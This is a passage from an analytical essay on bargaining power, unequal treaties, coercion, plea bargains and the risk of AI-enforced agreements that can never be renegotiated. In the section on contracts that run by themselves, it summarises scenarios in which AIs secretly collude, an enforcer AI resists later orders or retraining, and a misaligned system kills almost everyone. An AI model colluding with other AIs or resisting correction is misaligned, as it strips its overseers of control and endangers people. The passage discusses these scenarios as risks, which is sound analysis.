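Historians usually count this as the first of China's "unequal treaties", as USC's *Treaty of Nanjing (Nanking), 1842* notes. Later ones let foreign consuls try their own citizens for crimes in China and limited the tariffs China could charge. In 1843 Britain also obtained a most-favoured-nation clause, which gave it any privilege China later granted to another country. Other powers got similar clauses, so each benefited whenever another forced a new concession out of China.

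Japan signed its treaties of 1858 without losing a war. American warships had forced it to open two ports in 1854. Four years later, the American consul Townsend Harris warned Japanese officials that British and French fleets would soon arrive from China and demand worse terms than his. Japan signed with the United States, and then with the Netherlands, Russia, Britain and France. The treaties opened more ports, put foreigners under their own consuls' courts and limited Japan's control over its tariffs. Harris could present his treaty as protection against Britain and France, and given their war in China, he may have been right.

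Japan spent the next decades building a navy and writing legal codes on Western models. Britain agreed in 1894 to give up its consular courts in Japan and did so in 1899, and Japan regained full control of its tariffs in 1911. Meanwhile, in 1876, Japan had used warships to impose a similar treaty on Korea, even though the same method had been used against it.

China waited much longer. It won back control of its tariffs around 1930, but Britain and the United States kept their special courts there until 1943, when they needed China as an ally against Japan. Under the Treaty of Nanking, Britain was to hold Hong Kong "in perpetuity" (The National Archives, *Treaty of peace and friendship, commerce, indemnity (Treaty of Nanking)*). Britain returned it in 1997, when its lease on most of the colony's land ran out.

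Both countries had complained about these terms for decades. The terms changed once the stronger states stood to gain from changing them or could no longer easily enforce them. This fits bargaining theory well, and it means an unfair treaty can last as long as the gap in power that produced it.

### Dividing other people's land

The Treaty of Tordesillas would pass most tests of a fair negotiation. After Columbus's first voyage, the pope drew a line in the Atlantic and assigned the lands beyond it to Spain. Portugal objected, and in 1494 the two kingdoms moved the line west, to 370 leagues from the Cape Verde Islands. Spain got most of the Americas, while Portugal protected its route around Africa and later claimed Brazil. The two sides were fairly evenly matched, had capable negotiators and avoided a war. The agreement formally lasted until 1750, when the two kingdoms replaced it with borders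 closer to where their settlers lived.

The parties divided lands where millions of people already lived, without asking them. An agreement can suit every party that negotiates it and still do terrible harm to people who have no delegate.

Suppose the factory and the village agree on a tall chimney that carries the smoke to a second village. They divide the usual 100 into 75 and 25, so each gains 15, but the smoke leaves the second village 40 worse off. The three parties together lose 10. The two delegates could still truthfully tell their principals that the factory and the first village had both gained.

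Krier would give everyone an agent, which would help the second village if it had a right to clean air but couldn't afford a lawyer. The people of the Americas had a deeper problem because neither kingdom recognised their right to refuse. A delegate could have objected for them but would have had nothing to trade. Others, such as animals, can't instruct a delegate at all. In Tomasik's compromise between ecologists and animal welfarists, the animals have no say in how many of them will go on suffering.

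### Force and economic pressure

International law used to accept treaties that one side had obtained by force. One speaker in a drafting debate said the old rule upheld "even treaties concluded at pistol point" (United Nations, 1966). The United Nations' *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties* (1969), in force since 1980, changed this in two articles.

Under Article 51, consent to a treaty has no legal effect if it was obtained by threatening the person who signed. In 1939 Germany made Czechoslovakia's president and foreign minister sign a treaty that put much of their country under German rule. According to the United Nations record, Sir Humphrey Waldock, who led the drafting of the article, said they had been "locked up without food" and threatened until they signed. The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on the Law of Treaties* (1966) explains that the rule also covers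 threats against a negotiator's family and threats to ruin his career by exposing a private indiscretion.

Article 52 voids a treaty obtained by threatening or using force against the state itself, in violation of the principles of the United Nations Charter. The Commission wanted such treaties to be void from the start, even if the victim later decided it liked the terms. Once the threat had gone, the two states could make a new treaty as legal equals. In the factory example, the two sides would have to bargain again from the original 60 and 10 instead of the 58 and 0 that the dirty fuel created.

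The drafters disagreed about economic pressure. Some members of the Commission wanted the article to cover a threat to "strangle the economy of a country". The majority limited it to force and left the exact meaning of force to later interpretation of the Charter. In a subcommittee of the Asian-African Legal Consultative Committee, now AALCO, most members wanted to add "economic or political pressure", but Japan's member preferred the Commission's text. According to AALCO, Sierra Leone said that one-sided "gin-bottle" agreements had long bound former colonies.

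At the Vienna conference, nineteen states proposed including economic and political pressure, but withdrew the proposal after strong Western opposition. The conference instead adopted a separate declaration condemning military, political and economic pressure in treaty-making, printed in the United Nations (1969) Final Act. The declaration is not part of the convention and does not void any treaty.

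There is a good argument for the narrower rule. Every bargainer threatens to withhold something, if only its agreement. If economic pressure were enough to void a treaty, a poor country could escape almost any deal with a rich one, and rich countries would be reluctant to sign.

But the narrow rule allows threats that can do as much damage as warships. In Nash's theory of threats, it makes no difference whether the harm comes from a naval bombardment or a trade embargo. A better rule might distinguish refusing a new benefit from threatening to take away something the other side has a right to. States would first have to agree on those rights, and the same difficulty arises in deciding whether the village's consent is valid.

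The convention offers no help with the older treaties. The Commission was clear that the rule on force does not reach back to treaties made before the modern law on force existed. Oosterlinck and colleagues still think Haiti might have a plausible legal claim against France, though they admit that France might win. (States can sometimes leave a treaty because circumstances have changed, but that is a separate doctrine.)

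### Power and rules in trade

States can also limit economic pressure by agreeing in advance on how they will bargain. The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) of 1947 and its successor, the World Trade Organization (WTO), rely on two rules, explained in *Trade Wars* (Mattoo and Staiger, 2019).

The first is the most-favoured-nation rule, which here binds all members. If the United States pressures India into a lower tariff on machinery, German and Japanese exporters get the lower tariff too, so the United States gains less from applying the pressure. The clause that helped the foreign powers in China can therefore protect weak countries when it also binds strong ones. The second is reciprocity, which means that each country's tariff cuts should increase its imports by about as much as its exports grow. This largely settles the terms of exchange before the talks begin, so bargaining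 power affects them less.

Mattoo and Staiger contrast this with bargaining in which countries threaten tariffs above the levels they have promised. Such threats work best against a partner that sells a lot to the threatening country and buys little from it, because such a partner can do little damage in return. Once earlier rounds have captured most of the gains from freer trade, a country that wants better terms has to get them at another country's expense, though the new deal can be just as efficient as the old one.

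Formal equality doesn't remove differences in power either. WTO members decide by consensus, so in principle any country can block a decision, but some are better able than others to keep up a veto, according to *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization* (2005). Steinberg's *In the Shadow of Law or Power?* (2002) finds that bargaining under the rules produces roughly symmetrical agreements that benefit everyone. When strong states use power from outside the rules, the agreements are lopsided and may leave some members worse off, even though every member formally accepted them.

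A country can accept a deal that leaves it worse off than before if refusing would leave it even worse off. The creation of the WTO shows how this can happen. The major trading powers left the old GATT and joined the new organisation, so countries that disliked the new package couldn't keep the old arrangement. Suppose a small country gets 20 under the old rules and would get 12 under the new ones. It would normally refuse. But if the large countries leave and the old rules are then worth only 5 to it, a loyal delegate will advise it to sign, since signing leaves it 7 better off than refusing, even though it is still 8 worse off than the year before.

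Mattoo and Staiger also explain why a very powerful country might want rules that restrain it. Suppose the village must close its workshops to prepare for a deal before the terms are final, which cuts what it would get without a deal from 10 to 2. A dominant factory could then offer it 3. A village that foresees this will refuse to start talking, which leaves the factory with 60. If the factory can commit in advance to paying 25, the village will take part and the factory will get 75.

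By the same reasoning, support for the rules should fade as the strong party becomes less dominant. If the factory could push the village no lower than 12, the village would negotiate without any promise, and the factory would get 88 by bargaining freely. Mattoo and Staiger suggest that this helps explain why American support for the trade rules declined as other economies caught up. Their model is simplified, and domestic politics could explain much of the decline.

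They doubt that abandoning the rules would serve the United States in the long run, because other countries could copy its tactics and a future dominant power might face no restraint. Rules can also save time. The historian Gerard Curzon, whom they quote, says that in older trade talks everyone opened with very low offers and nobody knew how far the other side would go. Reciprocity reduced this manoeuvring, so in this case a fairer procedure may also have been more efficient.

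### Plea bargains

Criminal courts in the United States depend on settlements made under threat. In a plea bargain, a defendant admits guilt in return for a lighter sentence or fewer charges. Roughly nine in ten federal defendants plead guilty, and about one in fifty goes to trial. The prosecutor and the court save the cost of a trial, and the defendant avoids the risk of a much longer sentence.

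Suppose an innocent woman has a 30% chance of being convicted of a crime that carries five years in prison. Her expected sentence at trial is 1.5 years, so if that is all she cares about, she refuses a plea offer of two years. The prosecutor then threatens to add a charge that would raise the sentence to 20 years. Her expected sentence at trial is now six years, so she accepts the offer, even though the evidence against her hasn't changed. The prosecutor loses almost nothing by making the threat, and she has every reason to believe it.

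The US Supreme Court allowed this kind of threat in *Bordenkircher v. Hayes* (1978). Paul Hayes had passed a forged cheque for $88.30. The prosecutor offered to recommend five years if Hayes pleaded guilty, and threatened to seek a mandatory life sentence under a repeat-offender law if he didn't. Hayes refused and received life. The court upheld the sentence by five votes to four, reasoning that Hayes had been free to accept or reject the offer and that the prosecutor could legally have brought the heavier charge from the start.

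A better adviser can make a large difference, though. In *Lafler v. Cooper* (2012), a man who had shot a woman turned down a plea offer of roughly four to seven years in prison after his lawyer wrongly told him that the state couldn't prove he meant to kill her, because he had hit her below the waist. He went to trial and received at least 15 years. The Supreme Court held that defendants have a right to competent advice about plea offers.

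A loyal AI delegate would probably have saved Cooper from his mistake. It could also have told Hayes more precisely how likely he was to lose, but it could not have removed the threat of a life sentence. For the innocent woman in the example, good advice might well be to plead guilty.

### What better representation could have changed

Some of the weaker parties knew little about what they were signing. Chinese and Japanese officials had little experience of foreign consular courts or treaty tariffs, and some Chinese officials thought it convenient to let foreigners judge their own people. An AI delegate that had read every earlier treaty could have warned them, and might have asked for a time limit or for the same privileges in return. Britain might have agreed to some of this if it cared more about the ports than about these terms, but we can't know.

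France also misjudged how much Haiti could pay. Oosterlinck and colleagues describe rumours that Haiti's former king had left a treasure of 250 million francs, and a French banker put the state's annual revenue at 37 million when it was probably below 3 million by their lower estimate. Coffee, Haiti's main export, lost about 40% of its price between 1825 and 1830. Competent delegates on both sides could have exchanged reliable accounts and tied the payments to the price of coffee. That might have spared Haiti a default and French investors a bad loan, but Haitians would still have been paying the people who had enslaved them.

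AI delegates would also make it harder to coerce negotiators personally, because a program doesn't need food and has no family to threaten, although an opponent might hack it.

Whom a delegate represents also matters. Boyer signed for Haiti, but its people paid the indemnity through taxes, and one historian counts their opposition to it among the causes of the revolution that drove him out in 1843. A delegate loyal to the state might have served Boyer's interests against those of the coffee growers.

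Boyer would still have faced warships carrying 528 cannons, a threat he understood without an adviser. If invasion was the likely alternative, a perfectly loyal delegate might have told him to sign.

These cases are also notorious because their terms were so bad. Unequal states have signed many treaties that caused no lasting resentment, so we can't tell from these cases how often power leads to terrible terms. Most deals between AI agents would also take place under laws that forbid violence. A delivery company can't legally use force against residents who refuse its price, but it can threaten to stop serving them, and an employer can threaten to move away. The Vienna Convention's rule against coercion doesn't cover economic pressure of this kind, and delegates would make such threats faster and easier to deliver.

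## What happens when an unfair agreement can never be broken

Haiti got its debt to France reduced after it stopped paying. Many other bad agreements also get renegotiated when one side stops complying or a court declines to enforce them. If AI can enforce agreements as easily as it negotiates them, these renegotiations may stop.

### Ways out of a bad contract

Courts can cancel a contract that someone signed under duress, meaning because of an improper threat. In *Austin Instrument v. Loral* (1971), Loral had promised the US Navy radar sets by fixed dates and depended on Austin for some of the parts. Austin stopped delivering and demanded higher prices and a second contract. Loral couldn't find another supplier in time, so it agreed and sued afterwards. New York's highest court ruled that Loral could get the extra money back.

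Courts can also refuse to enforce unconscionable terms, which are grossly one-sided and leave one party little real choice about accepting them. A furniture shop in Washington sold goods on instalments under a clause that let it reclaim everything a customer had bought there until she had paid for all of it. Ora Lee Williams had paid about $1,400 of $1,800 over five years when she fell behind after buying a stereo, and the shop tried to take everything back. In *Williams v. Walker-Thomas Furniture* (1965), an appeals court ruled that judges could refuse to enforce unconscionable contracts and told the lower court to reconsider hers.

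Bankruptcy helps people who can no longer pay, even if their contracts were fair. A court divides what they have among their creditors and cancels most of the remaining debt. American courts generally ignore a borrower's promise never to file for bankruptcy, because lenders would otherwise put that promise in every loan.

People can also break a contract. Courts in common-law countries usually make them pay for the other side's loss instead of forcing them to do what they promised, and won't enforce penalties far above any likely loss.

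Some commitments are unenforceable because they last too long. In California, nobody can hold an employee to a personal services contract for more than seven years. Warner Bros. suspended the actress Olivia de Havilland whenever she turned down a role, then added the missed time to her contract. In 1944 a California court ruled that seven years meant seven calendar years, which left her free to work elsewhere.

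Treaties offer fewer ways to leave than private contracts do, because states can't go bankrupt and often have no court to turn to. Under the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*, a state can end a treaty if the other side commits a material breach, such as violating a provision essential to the treaty's purpose. Article 62 also lets a state leave after an unforeseen and fundamental change of circumstances. The original circumstances must have been an essential basis for signing, and the change must radically transform what the state still has to do.

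States can invoke this rule only in exceptional circumstances, according to Energy Charter's *Sunset Clause (Article 47 of the ECT) in relation to Article 62*. In 1977, Hungary agreed with Czechoslovakia to build dams on the Danube. It later invoked the rule to get out of the agreement, citing the fall of communism, the project's falling profitability and new knowledge about environmental damage. The International Court of Justice rejected the argument in 1997. A village that slowly grew richer would have an even weaker case, since anyone could have foreseen that change.

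All these ways out of an agreement depend on a court or a party being able to stop it. The furniture shop had to ask a judge for Williams's belongings, de Havilland could refuse to work, and Hungary stopped building years before the court ruled against it.

### Contracts that run by themselves

A *smart contract* is a program that holds money or controls a device and acts automatically when a set condition is met. Nick Szabo, who coined the term in the 1990s, described a car that would return control to the bank if the borrower missed payments. Some American car lenders now fit devices that stop the engine from starting when a borrower misses payments. The lender doesn't need to go to court to disable the car. The borrower can still sue, but she has to find a lawyer and get to court without it.

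Bankruptcy would be weaker too. If a program took the village's payments out of wages before the money reached anyone's bank account, a court that later cancelled the debt would have to trace the money and order someone to return it.

So far, people have been able to override such programs when they cared enough. In 2016 someone exploited a flaw in The DAO, an investment fund that ran as a smart contract on the Ethereum network, and took about $50 million worth of Ethereum's currency. The program's code allowed this. But people still controlled the computers that ran Ethereum and could change its records. Most of them switched to a version in which the investors got their money back.

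Constant monitoring would close off quieter ways out of an unfair agreement. A village that struggles to meet its obligations can now fall a little short without anyone noticing, but a delegate that measures every delivery would catch the shortfall on the first day. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* describes a superintelligent AI that would monitor the whole world to keep the peace. The surveillance is meant to be minimally intrusive, but the AI would still have to see enough to catch someone preparing a bioweapon, and it would have to stop anyone from building a rival AI.

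AI systems might even enforce an agreement against the people who built them. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues, has two endings. In one, the United States and China create an AI called Consensus-1 that must enforce their treaty despite any later orders or attempts to retrain it. In the other, the two countries' AIs design Consensus-1 together, supposedly to make both nations flourish, and each country installs it under international monitoring. But the AIs have secretly made a deal with each other, and Consensus-1 serves their goals and eventually kills almost everyone.

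In a comment on a later scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a reader describes a Consensus-1 that enforces fixed shares. One AI may use at most 25% of the resources in space and another at most 50%. Humans distribute the rest through companies and markets, and robot police deal with anyone who takes more than their share.

These stories show that an unbreakable agreement would require the parties to give the enforcer enough power to resist them. They couldn't take that power back if they later found a mistake in the terms. The stories don't show that such an AI is likely, and an ordinary contract is less worrying because a government that still controls the computers can order someone to stop the program.

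### The same deal, fixed and renegotiated

Suppose the agreement between the factory and the village is worth 100 every year. Without it, the factory could always get 60. The village could get only 10 at first, but as it grows richer this rises to 40 over four decades. If the two sides renegotiate every ten years and split the surplus equally, as Nash's theory predicts, the village's share rises too. If they instead fix the first division forever, the factory gets 75 and the village 25 every year.

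| Years | Village without a deal | Village if they renegotiate | Village if the division is fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 10 | 25 | 25 |
| 11–20 | 20 | 30 | 25 |
| 21–30 | 30 | 35 | 25 |
| 31–40 | 40 | 40 | 25 |

Over forty years, the village gets 1,300 if the sides renegotiate and 1,000 if they don't. The fixed deal was a Pareto improvement when they signed it, but from year 21 it leaves the village worse off than no deal would.

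A right to break the deal and pay damages wouldn't help the village. In the third decade, it would gain 5 a year by leaving but owe the factory the 15 the factory would lose. Paying damages is worthwhile only when the two sides together would do better without the deal, which isn't true here. The village needs an expiry date, or a law against very long contracts.

Yet a perfectly loyal delegate might sell the right to renegotiate. The village's loss of 300 starts more than ten years after it signs. At the discount rates used earlier, 15% a year for the village and 5% for the factory, the village values that loss at only about 10 today, while the factory values the matching gain at about 80. Any payment from the factory between 10 and 80 today would make both better off by their own reckoning, so a delegate acting for today's villagers should recommend it. Many of the people who will bear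 the loss in the fourth decade haven't been born, and nobody negotiates for them.

### How long it could last

An unfair contract that lasts forty years is already harmful, and artificial general intelligence (AGI) would make much longer commitments possible, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) argue in *AGI and Lock-in*. They define AGI as AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. They think an institution built from such systems could pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions.

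Their argument begins with how to preserve the goal. Written rules leave gaps, because the people who wrote them aren't there to say how they apply to new cases. An AI could learn in detail what the founders wanted, and the institution could store that AI unchanged and run it whenever a question arose. Keeping several copies protects against errors. If each copy has an independent 1% chance of corruption, the chance that most copies are wrong is about 0.03% with three copies and about 0.001% with five. An earthquake could destroy many copies in one place, so the institution would spread them around the world.

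The AI systems that do the institution's work must also keep its goal as they learn new things. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests resetting them often to a tested state, having less experienced copies check their decisions, and taking a majority vote among many copies. Rulers who feared change enough could also ban any research or philosophy that might cause it. An unjust agreement would then survive because nobody would be allowed to do the thinking that could show it was unjust.

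Finally, the institution has to survive its enemies. The argument assumes it already has unchallenged military and economic power. Past states fell to invaders, their own soldiers, or disputes over who should succeed a dead ruler. A world institution would face no foreign invaders, at least on Earth, and its AI soldiers would neither rebel nor die. Watching the population would also be affordable. In 2022 it cost about $10 an hour to rent computing power that probably matched or exceeded a human brain's. According to the paper, one AI guard for every person would be feasible, though far less surveillance would be enough.

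Finnveden and colleagues are confident about storage and defence, but less confident about keeping the AI systems loyal. They claim that such stability is feasible, but not that it is likely. Some causes of change that AI would remove may have mattered less than they seem. An analysis by Anders Sandberg, cited in the paper, found that the average dictator would stay in power only about four years longer if ageing were eliminated. The economist Robin Hanson has described a future in which colonies in space keep competing and diverging, so no single set of values becomes dominant.

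Later scenarios challenge the assumption of loyalty most directly. In the second ending of *AI 2027*, the monitoring fails because both governments rely on AI systems to design Consensus-1. *AGI and Lock-in* anticipates part of this objection, arguing that if nobody learns to align AI with human goals, the likely result is rule by misaligned AI, which would be no easier to reverse. This is a fair answer to someone who expects ordinary politics to continue, but it doesn't help anyone who hoped to use AI to make a good agreement permanent.

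Nobody would build a world institution to enforce a contract about smoke, so the danger lies mainly in agreements among the strongest states or companies, which would set the rules for everyone else's contracts. Those agreements could become permanent without anyone deciding that they should. The founders of an institution could give it enough protection to last a few decades, then add more as they grew more certain of what they wanted.

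### When the strong can't bind themselves

Strong parties can break agreements too, and weak ones often suffer most when they do. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty at Fort Laramie that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux and required the consent of three quarters of their adult men for any later transfer of the land. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and in 1877 Congress took the hills with signatures from about a tenth of the men. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million in compensation, which the Sioux have refused because they want the land. They might have kept it if the treaty had had an enforcer that neither side could overrule.

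The economist Daron Acemoglu explains the general problem in *Why Not a Political Coase Theorem?* (2003). If Coase's reasoning applied to politics, powerful people would choose efficient policies and bargain over the gains. A ruler whose taxes discourage farmers from planting could promise lower taxes in return for a share of the bigger harvest. But nobody can enforce the ruler's promise the way the state enforces a contract between two farmers. Once the crop is in the ground, he can raise the tax again. The farmers know this and plant less, so both sides lose. Nobody can enforce promises made to the ruler either. If he gives up power in return for a pension, his successors can stop paying it.

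For *The Political Coase Theorem*, Galiani, Torrens and Yanguas tested this in a laboratory. Social outcomes improved when players had more ways to commit themselves, even when some players had more of them than others or when using them required a redistribution of political power. This supports Acemoglu's claim about efficiency. But players in a laboratory can't build an army, and a better total doesn't mean that the weaker players got a fair share.

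The village could face the same problem. Suppose it can block the only road to the factory this year, but the factory will open a second road next year. The village could use the blockade now to force the factory to remove its dirtiest furnace for good, which would give the village 20 a year and the factory 55. The factory offers to pay the village 25 a year instead and keep 75. But once the second road opens, the factory could cut the payment to 12, and the village would accept because it would otherwise get only 10. Over ten years the offer is worth 25 + 9 × 12 = 133 to the village, compared with 200 if the furnace goes, so a loyal delegate has to turn it down. If someone could hold the factory to its promise, the village would get 250 over ten years, and the factory would get 750 instead of 550.

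An unbreakable agreement also protects a party whose bargaining position is getting worse. If the factory's alternative rises to 80 while the village's stays at 10, renegotiation would leave the village with 15, whereas an unbreakable agreement would keep it at 25. Workers whose skills AI is about to replace might reasonably prefer an unbreakable agreement now to a better one that they would have to renegotiate in ten years.

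But a credible promise of money can also replace a transfer of power. Acemoglu and James Robinson argue that many European elites in the nineteenth century extended the vote because they feared revolution. A promise to redistribute wealth wouldn't have been enough, because the elites could have broken it once the danger had passed. The vote was much harder to take back. With a perfect enforcer, the elites could have offered workers a fixed yearly payment and kept political power. The workers might have accepted, and their descendants would have had no vote with which to ask for more.

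It also matters who builds the enforcer. If the factory's engineers write the program, it might collect every debt the village owes and ignore the factory's own violations. The village would be unable to leave and still couldn't rely on the factory's promises. To make its promises believable, the factory would have to give up control of enforcement, and the village would need its own experts to check that it had.

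### Exits that nobody can sign away

An expiry date is the simplest way to keep a bad agreement from lasting forever. If the deal in the forty-year example ended after twenty years and the sides then renegotiated every decade, the village would get 1,250, most of what it would have got by renegotiating from the start. The end of a lease also helped return Hong Kong to China. But if the factory has become stronger by the time the deal expires, the expiry date will help the factory.

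The effect of a review clause depends on what happens when the sides can't agree on new terms. If the old terms continue, the factory can refuse every proposal and keep 75. The threat point is then 75 for the factory and 25 for the village, so there is no surplus to divide. If the deal lapses instead, the factory has to bargain from 60. In year 21 the village gets 25 if the old terms continue and 35 if the deal lapses, although the two clauses could look almost identical in a long contract.

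The parties can also agree that some event will void the deal. They could tie it to a number that both sides can check, such as average income in the valley. This would work better than voiding the deal if the village would do better without it, because the factory would dispute what the village could have got. Even with such a number, a factory with better forecasts could propose conditions that sound generous and will almost never occur.

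Forethought's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* proposes several guardrails, including a limit on what anyone can stake. Such a limit works even when nobody foresees what will go wrong. If the village can pledge no more than a fifth of its future income, even a terrible contract leaves it with the other four fifths. The limit has to cover all its contracts together, or the village could sign five and pledge all of its income.

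Loyal delegates would bargain away most of these protections if they could, just as they might sell the right to renegotiate. Bankruptcy protects borrowers because they can't waive it in advance, and the seven-year limit on de Havilland's contract protected her because no studio could make her sign for longer. A legislature could write similar rules for AI agents and require every self-executing contract to include a way for a court to stop it.

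A legislature could also bind the two sides differently. The factory's promise to pay at least 25 might be permanent, while the village could reopen the deal every ten years. The village would keep its 25 if its position got worse, and get more if it improved. The factory would bear all the risk, so it would probably offer less at first, or go to another valley if the rule cost it too much.

No legislature can impose such rules on the United States and China. The two governments would have to choose them, as they do in *AI 2040: Plan A*, a more hopeful scenario from Kokotajlo's team. As Rodriguez and Cox describe it, the two reach a verified deal that bans runaway AI development, spreads the technology's power widely and keeps everything reversible. Each government could insist on these terms because the other needs its signature.

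Smaller countries have much less leverage. The night-watchman essay suggests that the peacekeeping AI might need an explicit exception for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan to get China to join, and calls this sad but perhaps necessary. Taiwan would need a way to reopen such an agreement more than anyone, but the great powers could sign it without Taiwan's consent.

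## Why a powerful party might accept fairer terms

A powerful party can refuse an expiry date, a review clause or any other protection for the weaker side, but it sometimes has selfish reasons to agree. If the villagers resent the factory's terms, they may work slowly, block the road or break the deal at the first chance, much as people in ultimatum games reject insulting offers. If they consider the terms legitimate, they will comply even when nobody forces them to, and the factory will need fewer guards and lawyers.

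Suppose the villagers would accept 25 a year for ten years and then break the deal, returning the factory to 60 and the village to 10. The factory would gain 15 a year from the deal, or 150 in total. If it offered the village 30 instead, it would gain only 10 a year, but it would gain more overall if the deal lasted more than fifteen years. If the factory discounts the future at 5% a year, the deal would have to last about eighteen. Stability can't justify an equal division here, because the factory would get 50 a year with the deal and 60 without it. The factory would accept 50 only if the villagers could do enough damage to bring what it gets without a deal below that.

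### Do fair peace agreements last longer?

Civil wars offer some evidence, because either side can go back to fighting if it dislikes the terms. In *Distributive justice and the durability of peace agreements*, Druckman and Albin examined 16 agreements, from Zimbabwe's in 1980 to Sierra Leone's in 1996. They scored each text from 0 (absent) to 2 (central) on four principles: equality, proportionality (such as giving each group seats in line with its size), compensation for past harm, and need. Two people scored the agreements independently, and their totals correlated at 0.87. To measure durability, the study used George Downs and Stephen Stedman's ratings of each agreement as a failure, a partial success or a success.

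Equality was the only principle that predicted which agreements lasted. Its correlation with durability was 0.76, and no other principle had a correlation above 0.16. The average equality score was 1.87 for the five successes (Guatemala, Mozambique, Namibia, Nicaragua and Zimbabwe), 1.33 for the five partial successes and 0.67 for the five failures.

Those averages leave out Rwanda, which Druckman and Albin dropped from their main statistics because an embattled president had signed its 1993 agreement under pressure. The agreement scored well above average for justice overall, but it collapsed, and genocide followed within a year. The correlation for equality is the same with or without Rwanda, but the case shows that fair terms do little good if the stronger side never intended to honour them.

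Good prospects for peace could also be the cause of equal terms rather than their result. Where a conflict involves few armed groups and no hostile neighbours, the sides may find it easier both to treat each other as equals and to stop fighting. Druckman and Albin controlled for an index of eight such difficulties, and the correlation fell only to 0.63. But the index doesn't measure how tired the armies were or whether their leaders trusted each other. Druckman and Albin infer cause from timing, since the terms come before the peace, but people choose terms partly because of what they expect to happen. A government that knows it will need the rebels' cooperation may offer them seats in the cabinet, and the peace may then last because of that need rather than the seats.

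*Equality Matters* (Albin and Druckman, 2012) re-examined the same cases and found that equality mattered whether or not the sides were evenly matched. This counts against the explanation that equal power produces both equal terms and a lasting peace. Equal treatment and shared political authority went with durable agreements. *Drivers of Durable Peace* (Wagner and Druckman, 2016), which assessed the same 16 cases over the eight years after each agreement, found no such link for equal duties to disarm. It also found that peace agreements did not bring economic stability. *Justice Matters* (Druckman and Wagner, 2019) again linked justice to lasting peace in 50 agreements from 1957 to 2008. With that many cases, the pattern is unlikely to be a coincidence, but fair terms were not assigned at random, so they may not be what made the peace last.

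Governments seldom negotiate with rebels they have already defeated. So even if equality makes peace last, the studies mostly show what a strong party may gain by treating its opponents fairly while they still have an army.

### Votes to prevent a revolution

Most nineteenth-century workers had no army, but they could riot. When Earl Grey, the British prime minister, introduced electoral reform in 1831, he told Parliament that he wanted "to prevent the necessity of revolution". *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) builds on this explanation with a model of when frightened elites would share power and when only money.

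Suppose, in a simplified version, that workers get 10 a year if the rich pay no extra tax, and 20 if taxes are as high as is practical. The fighting in a revolution would destroy part of the economy, leaving workers with 15 a year from then on. But they can organise a revolution only in some years, perhaps during a war or a slump. In those years the rich can offer them 20, though everyone knows the extra payments will stop once the danger passes.

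If workers can threaten a revolution in two years out of ten, this offer is worth about 12 a year to them in the long run (0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 10). They would rather rebel than accept that, so the rich have to give them the vote, which lets them set taxes every year. If workers can do so in seven years out of ten, the offer is worth about 17, and the rich can buy them off while keeping political power. The rich concede nothing when no revolution threatens.

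So workers who can threaten revolution most often are the least likely to get real political power. Acemoglu and Robinson think this fits Germany, which had Europe's largest socialist party and got a welfare state long before it became a full democracy in 1919. In Britain, riots in Hyde Park in 1866 came shortly before a reform that raised the number of voters from 1.4 million to 2.5 million. Sweden's conservatives gave in only in 1918, when there were revolutions in Russia and Germany and protests at home. Workers gained a lot from these concessions. British taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to 19% in 1927, and the state began to pay for schools, pensions and unemployment insurance.

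Acemoglu and Robinson doubt that elites extended the vote because they had come to believe in democracy. Europeans had been reading Rousseau and Paine for decades, they argue, but the reforms came when there was unrest. They also doubt that Benjamin Disraeli's Conservatives widened the franchise in 1867 to win votes. The reform added far more voters in the towns, where the party was weak, than elsewhere, and the party lost the election the following year.

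Later research partly supports them. Aidt and Jensen (2011), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, tested the explanation on Europe between 1820 and 1938, using revolutions abroad as a sign of how threatened a government would feel. This reduces the risk of reverse causation, because a government's reforms are unlikely to have started a revolt in another country. They found that these revolutions made reform more likely. After the 1848 uprisings in France and Germany, for example, Denmark, Luxembourg, Belgium and the Netherlands introduced democratic reforms, according to Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*.

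Other economists have found motives besides fear. Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico argued in 2004 that politicians who answer to few voters hand out favours to small groups, while those who answer to many have to provide things that benefit everyone, such as clean water. Much of the elite might have preferred these shared benefits. In some international data, democracy was more likely where incomes were unequal but land was fairly evenly divided. This fits an explanation in which newly rich groups wanted protection from the state, and is hard to explain if only the poor's demand for redistribution mattered.

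A threat doesn't guarantee a concession either. In 1819 British cavalry charged a Manchester crowd that was demanding reform, and Parliament then restricted public meetings. The model also assumes that nobody can take the vote away. France gave all men the vote after its 1848 revolution, but the government took it from 2.8 million of them in 1850, and Louis Napoleon seized power the next year.

### Agreeing before anyone knows who will win

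A strong party may also share because it fears losing its own position. Forethought's *Should We Lock in Post-AGI Agreements Under Uncertainty?* (2026) gives the example of the United States and China racing to develop advanced AI. Each controls 10 units of resources today. One will gain an unstoppable lead and control 10,000 units, leaving the other with 1. Both governments think each side is equally likely to win.

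The paper assumes logarithmic utility, so every tenfold increase matters equally. On this scale, 10,000 units have a utility of 4 and 1 unit has a utility of 0. An even chance of either has an expected utility of 2, the same as 100 units for certain. If the two governments agree to take 5,000 units each, both get fifty times the 100 units that the gamble is worth to them.

If the United States has a probability *p* of winning, the least it would accept is 10^(4*p*) units, and the least China would accept is 10^(4(1 − *p*)):

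| Chance that the US wins | Least the US would accept | Least China would accept | Left to divide |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100 | 100 | 9,800 |
| 90% | 3,981 | 3 | 6,016 |
| 95% | 6,310 | 2 | 3,688 |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1 | 879 |

The United States would accept 5,000 if its chance of winning were at most about 92%. The same is true of China, so both would accept an even split if each side's chance of winning were between about 8% and 92%.

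But a side that would accept half can still hold out for more. If the United States has a 90% chance of winning the race, Nash's solution gives it about 8,850 units and China about 1,150. China does much better than it would by racing, which is worth less than 3 units to it, but the split is far from equal. Uncertainty leads loyal delegates to equal terms mainly when the two sides have equal prospects.

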